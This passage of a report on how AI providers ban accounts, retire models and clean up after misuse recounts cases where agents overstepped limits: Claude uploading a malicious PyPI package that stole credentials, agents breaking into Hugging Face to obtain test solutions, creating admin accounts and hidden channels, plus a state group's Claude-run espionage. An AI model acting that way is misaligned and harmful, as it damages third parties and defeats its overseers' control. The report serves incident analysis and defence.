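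A regional block can also give the provider a reason to ban someone whose purpose is unclear. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a researcher who was using Claude to develop painkillers from venom. It worried that the same work could produce paralysing agents, but said it banned the researcher for evading the regional block.

### From suspicion to appeal

An investigation can start with a single blocked request. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier could not identify the user, but investigators found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some of them linked to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic offers no service.

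Outsiders can also supply the first lead. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who was using Claude to write propaganda for a local radio station.

Investigators then look for connected accounts. If they ban the first one immediately, the operator may continue with the others, so Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. But the undiscovered accounts still work while investigators trace the network.

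Anthropic can warn a user, suspend an account or close it permanently. It can also demand proof of identity from users whose activity suggests abuse, and it bans those who fail to provide it.

After a ban, the provider may inform victims, the authorities and other companies. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and passed off AI characters as real people. At least 25,000 people talked to these characters over two weeks. Anthropic gave Apple and Google information about the apps and alerted the other AI developers whose models the studio used. OpenAI also gave industry partners and authorities findings from the ten cases in its June 2025 report, according to Virtualization Review's *Malware Scams Influence Ops OpenAIs War on Malicious AI* (2025).

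The banned user can appeal. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins but did not give an exact number.

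The group's operators chose the targets and connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion campaign.

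The operators had posed as employees of legitimate security firms, and each task looked acceptable on its own. Anthropic's systems detected the attack because it went on so long.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, and banned accounts as it found them. The group could presumably keep using each account until then. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took two to six hours to enter a database, copy its contents and report on their intelligence value. Even at six hours each, an attacker whose account stayed active for all ten days could have carried out 40 such thefts one after another.

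There is no evidence that anyone did. But Anthropic did not publish when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group had been active before September.

The ban also came too late to keep the group out of some networks. During the database theft, Claude created a hidden user account that the attackers could use to return, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. Only the victims could shut off this access. Anthropic's warning was therefore probably more useful than the ban to organisations the group had already breached. The company says it notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities.

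Claude was a less reliable hacker than the 80 to 90 per cent figure may suggest. It often exaggerated its findings, claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic originally wrote in its shorter summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see only what GTG-1002 did with Claude, so it would not know if the group had continued with another developer's model. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working.

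### What the counts measure

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. It has continued to publish new cases, including two clusters of accounts, probably from China, described in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes cases including large-scale extortion, North Korean employment fraud and ransomware sold by someone with only basic coding skills.

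Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them had used AI to write malware. These accounts are a tiny fraction of all bans, since Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in half a year for violations of every kind, including use from an unsupported country.

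OpenAI's largest enforcement figures concern distillation. On 20 November 2026 it published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes how it investigates coordinated attempts to copy its models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company took "enforcement actions" against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and the pace rose significantly over the summer.

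The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), describes these actions as bans on whole networks of accounts. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* uses the looser phrase "takes measures", which could also cover actions milder than a ban, such as Anthropic's warnings and suspensions.

Even an exact count of bans would measure the provider's effort better than the harm it prevented. Suppose an operator opens 1,000 accounts a day and each works for 20 days before the provider bans it. Once this has gone on for a while,

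working accounts = new accounts per day × average life in days,

so the operator has 20,000 working accounts, and the provider bans 7,000 a week. Now suppose the provider improves its detection so much that each account lasts only one day. The operator is down to 1,000 working accounts, yet the provider still bans 7,000 a week.

The number of bans can fall when the provider gets better at stopping fake accounts. If it prevents half of the fake registrations, it will have only 3,500 accounts a week to ban, and anyone judging it by its bans would conclude that it had become less vigilant.

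It would be more useful to know how long accounts worked before they were banned, what their users obtained and how soon those users came back. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, gives some of this information. It dates the earliest activity OpenAI found to the first week of July.

### How long bans hold

Anthropic's reports include several operators who had spare accounts or soon obtained new ones.

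| Operation | Accounts | What happened after bans |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial proxy network, reported in February 2026 | More than 20,000 at the same time | New accounts replaced the banned ones |
| Alibaba's collection of training data, 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in the first group | Alibaba quickly moved to a second group |
| The platform behind the chikungunya request, May 2026 | All those Anthropic had linked to it | The operator returned within days |

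The proxy network resold access to AI models in places where the models' developers did not offer it. Anthropic found that such networks spread their accounts across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single ban could disable a network. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the campaigns of three Chinese developers.

The chikungunya case is more worrying because Anthropic did more than close accounts. It also worked with partners to take down the connections the platform used to evade Anthropic's regional blocks, and it informed the authorities and other AI developers. The operator still regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform again through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's scientific users could still reach Claude through other companies that do not retain customers' requests.

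A ban that keeps an operator away for five days prevents about 3 per cent of the work they would otherwise have done over six months at a steady pace. It prevents more if the replacement accounts are weaker or more expensive, or if the interruption comes at a critical moment. Anthropic reports that the virus research continued to advance after the May bans, and that Claude helped edit the resulting documents.

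The operator also changed the platform so that sensitive biology questions went to other, more permissive models. Even if Anthropic had banned every account, the scientists might therefore still have gotten AI help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an influence operation that apparently went ahead without ChatGPT after the model refused to help. Members of the operation also ran models on their own machines. Nobody needs an account to run an open-weight model, though such models are less capable than the best hosted ones.

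Bans may work better than known returns suggest, because people who give up after one ban never appear in threat reports. But people who return undetected don't appear either. In both cases, the provider sees only that the old account is inactive, so we can't use the published cases to estimate what share of bans keep people out.

### Wrongful bans

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11 per cent of the appeals it received and 0.4 per cent of the accounts it banned in the same period. Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans, because a harmless user may not appeal and a reviewer may reject an appeal that deserved to succeed.

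If 11 per cent of all Anthropic's bans had been mistakes, it would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably far lower, since someone with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. Still, Anthropic admitted to 42,000 mistaken bans in six months, which is a lot, and some of those users may have depended on their accounts for work.

A provider that bans every account connected to a suspicious network will catch more replacement accounts, but it will also ban more people who merely bought access from the wrong reseller. Identity checks may help with both problems, because they make false accounts harder to open and give honest users a way to clear themselves. However, they also require honest users to hand over personal documents, and someone using a stolen account may benefit from a check that its owner has already passed.

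### What bans achieve

Bans make misuse more expensive. In the earlier example, suppose each new account costs the operator five dollars. If accounts last one day instead of 20, the cost per day of use rises from 25 cents to five dollars. That could make an operation that needs thousands of accounts all year unprofitable, but it will do little to deter a state agency or anyone who needs the model for only one afternoon.

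When a banned operation fails to find an audience, the ban may not be the reason. Anthropic says it stopped the French advertising agency before its fake news sites could build a real audience. But the sites had published at least 8,913 articles, and they were already running coordinated stories in September 2025, almost three months before the earliest bans covered by the 2026 report. They may have failed because few people wanted to read them. OpenAI likewise found that engagement with AI-written posts depended mainly on other things, notably how popular the posting account already was.

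The stronger argument for bans is the investigation that comes with them. Anthropic used the traces left by banned operators to build new detection tools, and sent technical details to companies that could remove fake profiles or apps. It also contacted victims of criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group. These criminals had stolen more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. The victims could then block the routes the criminals had used to get in, which no change to Claude could have done.

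A provider that hosts its model can keep records of how customers use it, which a developer that publishes the model's weights doesn't have. These records are an advantage even when a banned person returns, but they depend on the provider being able to see what customers do. The chikungunya platform sent its requests through a service that retained no data, so investigators had less to find and could warn fewer people.

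## Planned retirement, and retired models brought back

When a provider retires a model, every customer loses access on an announced date, whereas a ban affects only one customer. Retirements are routine, and Anthropic retired 20 model versions between November 2024 and November 2026. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retires models to free up capacity for new releases.

### How a retirement works

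The provider announces a retirement date, recommends a replacement and emails customers who still use the model. The model keeps working until then. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Customers who use a fixed snapshot have to switch to another model by its retirement date. An alias for the newest version keeps working but is redirected to a new model. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

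Customers can't always tell which kind of name they are using. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the plain name gpt-5-mini would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated snapshot behind it. OpenAI's schedule lists the same shutdown date for both, 11 December 2026.

OpenAI releases and retires models on separate schedules in ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) dates the model's release to 23 April, with API access a day later. By late November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* no longer listed GPT-5.5 among the models users could choose. Developers could still build on it through the API, where OpenAI had scheduled only one variant, a preview for cybersecurity work, to close.

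Removing a model from the app is therefore more a restriction than a withdrawal. Ordinary users lose the model, but anyone who opens a developer account can still use it, and other companies can build apps on it. Even an API shutdown may not be complete, because OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

### How much notice providers give

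OpenAI promises the longest notice of the three large American providers. As of June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* promised "advance notice" of the exact shutdown date but set no minimum notice period.

| Provider | Minimum notice for a generally available model | Recent notices |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | GPT-5.1: six months; GPT-4o: three months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
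| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days; Gemini 3.7 Flash: none in the release notes |

OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Specialised variants get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can also move faster if safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027, which is half the promised notice. It gives no reason for the short notice in its schedule.

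Anthropic still gives its minimum notice before retiring a model, but now rarely gives more. It gave customers about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, whose retirements it announced in the first half of 2025. All six of its notices from December 2025 to November 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* still attributed the 60 days it had given users of Claude 1 to that model's limited usage, which suggests that Anthropic then thought so short a period needed justifying.

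Google's notice periods vary the most. It gave three and a half months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In August 2026 it released Gemini 3.7 Flash at an introductory price meant to last until the end of the year. Eight weeks later it announced that it had replaced the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash and was already redirecting requests to the new model.

Google's assurance that the Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" did not last long either. It gave existing users that assurance on 18 September, when it limited the models to them. On 2 November it deprecated two of the models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints Google's announcements. From 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

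Customers may not get one consistent retirement date. According to *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's developer forum, one Google platform listed a closing date in October 2026 for a model while another said no date had been announced.

Google's rerouting prevents the sudden failure that usually occurs when a model is shut down. However, the customer's program then runs on a model its owner may never have tested, and the name in the code no longer matches the model in use. Without an error message, the owner may not notice the change.

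### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After users protested, the company restored the old model for paying subscribers while GPT-5 was still rolling out. Sam Altman promised them ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026).

OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company used their complaints to help design GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

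That gave subscribers 15 days, which is not long, although they had known since August that OpenAI wanted to retire the model. VentureBeat reported that developers had about three months to stop using chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that was kept in line with ChatGPT. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT users longer for some other models. The Decoder reports 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, a reasoning model.

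Business, enterprise and education customers also had longer than other users, and could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Other users kept their old conversations, but when they continued them, new replies came from a newer model.

OpenAI justified the final removal partly by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers.

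GPT-4o's return shows that a provider can undo a withdrawal as well as a deployment. OpenAI restored the model in response to complaints from paying customers. This was technically easy because OpenAI was still serving GPT-4o to developers and only had to offer it in the app again. OpenAI mentioned no new safety test or repair when it explained the return, whereas Fable 5 came back with a new classifier after government testing.

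The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had not presented the August removal as a safety measure and would have found it harder to restore a model it had just called dangerous. Still, there was already public evidence that GPT-4o was too sycophantic, and some of the people who wanted it back had become attached to it.

Restoring a model only for those who ask can undo most of the benefit of removing it. Suppose 100 users would be harmed over the next six months if a flattering model stayed in service, and 60 of them are subscribers who like it enough to switch back. Then R/F is at least 0.6, so the removal prevents at most 40 per cent of the harm, even if those 60 are a tiny fraction of all users. Nobody has published figures of this kind for GPT-4o. But if a model's main fault is encouraging dependence, the users it harms most are likely to be the ones who ask for it back.

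### What providers keep

A provider can bring back a retired model only if it still has the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It explained that retiring a model forces users who value it to leave it and stops researchers from studying it. It also said that a model might act against its operators to avoid being replaced, and that retirement might harm the model's own interests, if it has any.

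Anthropic also interviews a model before retiring it, records any preferences it expresses about future models and stores the report with the weights. After the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the company published guidance to help users move from one model to the next. A model's interview answers are weak evidence that it really has preferences, but keeping the record takes little effort.

So far Anthropic has promised to store its retired models, which is much easier than giving people access to them. In December 2026 it still only hoped to make past models publicly available again "at some point". To do so, it would need computers to run them on, and it retired them because computing capacity was limited. It would also have to restore the old system prompts and classifiers or build new ones.

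Thieves could also steal the stored weights. For most retired models, this would probably add little danger. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after its release, and open-weight models trail the best closed models by little enough time that a thief could probably download something about as capable by then. The danger is much greater with a model that the provider withdrew early because of what it could do. There may be no similar model to download, and the stolen weights would still have the ability that led to the withdrawal.

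The provider could withdraw such a model most completely by destroying the stored files, but nobody could then study what went wrong or restore the model if the concern proved unfounded. Destroying them is also harder for a provider that has promised to preserve all weights. Keeping the files offline and limiting access to a few people seems a better default, though they have to stay secure for decades.

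### What researchers lose

Scientists check results by repeating experiments, but once a company retires a hosted model, nobody outside the company can exactly repeat a study that used it. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement ends researchers' access for "ongoing and comparative studies", such as those that compare several generations of a model on the same test.

Rerouting can make this worse. Suppose a researcher reruns a 2025 experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro after Google has begun sending that model's requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unless API changes break the old code, the experiment will run, but the results will come from a different model. A researcher who missed the announcement could conclude that the original finding was wrong.

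Providers also retire settings that researchers relied on. One is temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Many experiments set it to zero so that answers vary less. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated it in July. So even a researcher who accepts a newer model as a substitute may be unable to run the old experiment on it.

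Studies that fine-tuned a hosted model have the same problem. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base model, so every fine-tuned GPT-4o is due to disappear from the standard API on 14 January 2027. OpenAI also plans to stop its remaining fine-tuning customers from training new versions of any model themselves on 6 January 2027.

These losses also make it harder to judge whether past reversals worked. The November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, the nearest substitute outsiders have for the versions involved in the April 2025 rollback, is due to close on the same January date. After that, outsiders will need OpenAI to share its records or run the models again to find out how much better the restored version was.

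Researchers can reduce the damage by saving every prompt and answer, and by repeating important experiments on an open-weight model. Saved answers let others check the analysis, but not ask the retired model new questions. A provider could help by giving qualified researchers access to its stored models. That would take far less computing power than serving the public and carry less risk than publishing the weights.

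### Retirement in an emergency

Providers give months of notice for their customers' benefit. OpenAI says customers need the time to evaluate replacements, test their software and finish switching models. The provider itself can stop serving a model in an evening, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

When a model is shut down in an emergency, customers have to do the same work after the shutdown. If moving to another model takes longer than the notice period, the customer has no tested replacement for the remaining days. A company that needs 45 days to move can finish within Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice. With no notice, it must either stop the service that used the model or run it on something untested for those 45 days.

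The policies cover urgent retirements only briefly. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance required a faster retirement. The November 2026 edition keeps the exception but drops the promise. Anthropic's policy states no exception to its 60-day notice period, yet users of Fable 5 got no notice. Customers should therefore rely on published notice periods only for ordinary retirements, and keep a second model tested and ready.

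Giving notice can also defeat the purpose of an emergency retirement, because people misusing the model learn when access will end and can spend the remaining weeks collecting the answers they need.

Some routine retirements cut off users in stages, which is a useful compromise. Google's cloud service blocks new access to a model a month before retiring it. OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service in three steps. In May 2026 it cut off organisations that had never used the service, and in July those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. It will cut off the rest in January 2027. A provider facing a dangerous fault could compress these steps into a few days and cut off established customers last. But a criminal group that already used the model heavily would also be among the last to lose access.

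Google's replacement of Gemini 3.7 Flash is probably the closest routine practice comes to an emergency withdrawal. Google took a generally available model out of service without cutting anyone off, because it had a newer one ready to answer the same requests. This would work well against a fault that only the old model has, but it would not help against a jailbreak that works on both, and the provider might then have to withdraw the replacement too.

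## Outputs and actions that remain after withdrawal

After a provider switches off a hosted model, the model's outputs stay wherever people or programs have put them. The provider's remaining options for dealing with those outputs depend on whether anyone has read, stored, published or executed them.

### Where an answer can end up

| What happened to the output | Example | What the provider can still do |
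|---|---|---|
| Someone read it | GPT-4o's reassurance to users who said they had stopped their medication | Send a correction |
| Someone stored it | A conversation in a user's chat history, or a file on a customer's disk | Delete or label the copy on its own servers |
| Someone published it | The fake news articles that a French agency wrote with Claude | Ask the website or a search engine to remove it |
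| A computer executed it | The hidden account that Claude created for the GTG-1002 spies | Tell the computer's owner what to look for |

A provider can send readers a correction, but it can't make them forget what they learned. It also can't delete an answer from a customer's database or from text that another developer is using to train a model.

Outputs that have been executed are the hardest to reverse, because deleting them doesn't undo their effects. For example, a hidden account created by spies would keep working even after everyone had deleted the command that created it.

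A provider's logs help with all four because they can record which account received an answer and when. The provider can then trace a bad answer to the people who got it and warn them. OpenAI could in principle have searched its records for answers from the April 2025 update that approved of stopping medication. But the logs don't show whether a user forwarded an answer to other people, and the provider can't take back even the copy it sent.

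### Agents that broke into other people's systems

A chatbot's answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent can issue commands that other computers carry out immediately. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. All the incidents below happened in tests or internal runs, not in public deployments.

| Victim | What the developer was doing | Agents' access | Developer found out | Developer gave notice |
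|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies (Anthropic) | Security tests in a partner's environment | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Internal security test | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | Internal training and evaluation | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September |

The models ran without some or all of the safeguards used in public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. They are much better evidence about the aftermath, because a hacked server needs the same repairs whether or not the model that hacked it was publicly available.

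The developers were also in an unusually good position to respond. They had no customers whose service would be interrupted and, unlike the investigators in the chikungunya case, they could read full records of what the model had done.

### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude broke into real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Anthropic had asked Claude to break into fictional companies' networks and find a hidden piece of text, and had told it that the test environment had no internet access. The environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied it.

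In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the target was real and stopped without being told to.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist, so it wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

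One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

PyPI limited the package's spread by removing it quickly. If the package had stayed up for a day and been installed at the same rate, it would have run on 360 systems. The number would probably have been lower, since automated scanners tend to check a package soon after it appears. But removing the package from PyPI did not undo what it had done on the 15 systems that had already run it. Their owners had to find the code and check what it had done, and the security company also had to deal with the stolen credentials.

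Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. This prevented further break-ins, but the runs that caused the three break-ins had already finished. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and on 30 July it was still trying to reach the third.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment while the company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke in to get them. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. A reduced-safeguard version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI offered to customers, also took part.

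Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their foothold and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and reported the incident to the police. The company advised its users to change their access tokens, which left some of the clean-up to people who had no part in the test or the response.

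Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Classifiers that make attacks harder can also slow recovery after one, which is a good reason to give incident responders vetted access in advance.

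On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on another company's storage service, and so discovered its own part in the attack. It contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI stopped the test that day and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for a week. The shutdown did help end a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own research network, which was still getting worse on 19 July.

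The agents behind that later intrusion used a different internal model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they made themselves administrators using key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, the software store that supplied packages to the test machines. Switching off the earlier model would not have prevented this, because its files would have remained. OpenAI had to delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disable 311 Artifactory repositories that agents were using to exchange messages, and rebuild much of the affected system.

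An earlier shutdown of the tests would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, if OpenAI had kept them off until it understood the suspicious activity it had already detected. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to such activity in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory system offline on 5 July but resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

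### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach began with a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI expected an experimental, internal-only model to answer it from published statistics. Instead, the model found a way to run commands on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. It says it found no evidence that the model had read patients' records.

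Services Australia took the portal offline 88 days after the break-in. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by day 54 but did not email the agency until day 83. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and closed the portal that evening.

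Stopping the model could not have protected the portal during those weeks, because the model had not created the flaw and anyone else who found it could have used it. Only Services Australia could fix it, and the agency did not know about it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

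Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but its warning was still inaccurate. OpenAI said in its first email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials and that the model had created one small test file. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's later statement that the model had retrieved credentials and written files. Before that statement, officials had told their minister that there was no evidence of access to credentials, and an agency that believes its credentials were not accessed has less reason to replace them.

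The public also first heard a milder account of what the agents had done. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the agents' contact with three other Australian bodies "entirely normal". Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible.

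The government then set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

### Warning the victims

As in the GTG-1002 case, the developers' warnings were probably more useful to most victims than switching off the models. At least three of the five organisations in these incidents learned of the break-in from the developer. Hugging Face did not, and Anthropic had not yet reached its third victim when it published its account.

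The developer has to find the incident before it can warn anyone, and the search can be expensive. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar behaviour, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review covered tests going back to November 2025, so some victims may have waited many months for a warning.

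Kwon told the hearing that it was better to warn people "even with partial information". That seems right, provided the developer says which facts are uncertain and sends corrections, because a false alarm may take the recipient a few days to check, while a late warning can leave a flaw open to criminals in the meantime.

### Replacing stolen credentials

A stolen password is useless once its owner replaces it, even if nobody knows how many copies exist or who has them. Replacing credentials is therefore more reliable than hunting for copies, but it works only for things that an owner can invalidate and can't make a copied database unreadable.

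The owner also has to know what the agents took. Hugging Face replaced more credentials than it knew were affected, which was sensible because one compromised credential left active could let an attacker back in.

Many systems sign the digital passes they issue with a secret key and accept any pass with a valid signature. Someone who steals the key can sign new passes even after the owner cancels the existing ones, so the owner has to replace the key to keep them out. The agents in OpenAI's network regained administrator access on 19 July by recovering a signing key and making a new pass with it.

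Accounts that an intruder has created have their own passwords, so they need to be dealt with separately. Changing every employee's password would leave them working.

### Taking copies down

A takedown request can get a copy deleted quickly when there is one obvious host that is willing to help. For example, after PyPI removed Claude's package, nobody could download it from there. But anyone who has already downloaded the file can repost it, as with published weights.

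Websites can look for reposted files with digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, so a site can block a known file without anyone opening it. But with an exact fingerprint, changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code. Some systems can recognise slightly altered pictures, but they still need a known picture to compare them with.

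An OpenAI agent downloaded a private archive of test material from Hugging Face, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. This made copies much harder to find, probably unintentionally, because none of the parts would match the original's fingerprint. Hugging Face could find the parts by tracing the agent's actions, but a site that received a reposted copy would have no record of those actions.

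How much a takedown achieves depends on how the remaining copies cause harm. Suppose 100 websites with equal readership carry an invented accusation against someone, and 95 remove it. The accusation loses 95 per cent of its future audience. If the websites instead carry a program for breaking into hospital computers, the five remaining copies may be enough to supply every criminal who wants it.

Deleting a copy too quickly can also destroy evidence. OpenAI arranged to preserve its agents' files on the outside storage service before removing them from public view. It found Hugging Face's credentials in those files. If the files had been deleted instead, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that its agents were responsible.

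### Recognising a model's text by its watermark

Unlike a fingerprint, which identifies a particular file, a watermark can identify text that came from a particular model. The provider adds this statistical pattern while the model is writing. In one design, the provider uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. The text still reads normally, but someone with the key can work out which group was favoured at each step and count how often the chosen word came from it.

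In an ordinary text of 200 words, about 100 would come from the favoured groups by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.

If 130 of the words come from the favoured groups, the count is more than four standard deviations above the expected number. Fewer than one unmarked text in 10,000 would have a count that high, so the provider can be fairly confident that its model wrote the text.

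Suppose somebody rewrites enough of the text to bring the count down to 115. About one in 50 unmarked texts would score at least that high. If the provider searched a million pages written by people and flagged every page that scored 115 or more, it would wrongly flag about 20,000. With a stricter limit, it would miss the rewritten text.

Watermarking works best on long, lightly edited articles. A watermark could have helped search engines find copies of the French agency's fake news articles. It works less well for short messages, which have few words to count, and for code, where there is often little choice about what comes next. It would not identify the private data that agents took from Hugging Face, because no model wrote that data.

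Even when a match is certain, it only gives the provider evidence for a takedown request, which the host can refuse. The provider also has to find the text before testing it, so it can't check private messages or files on other people's computers.

A provider can't add a watermark to answers that people already have, so it has to watermark the model's output from the first day of deployment, before it knows whether anything will go wrong. It also has to keep the secret key after it withdraws the model, since copies of the model's text may keep appearing for years.

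## Models trained on a withdrawn model's outputs

A new model trained on a hosted model's answers keeps what it learned in its weights, even if the developer later deletes the answers. Researchers call this kind of training distillation, the hosted model the teacher, and the new model the student.

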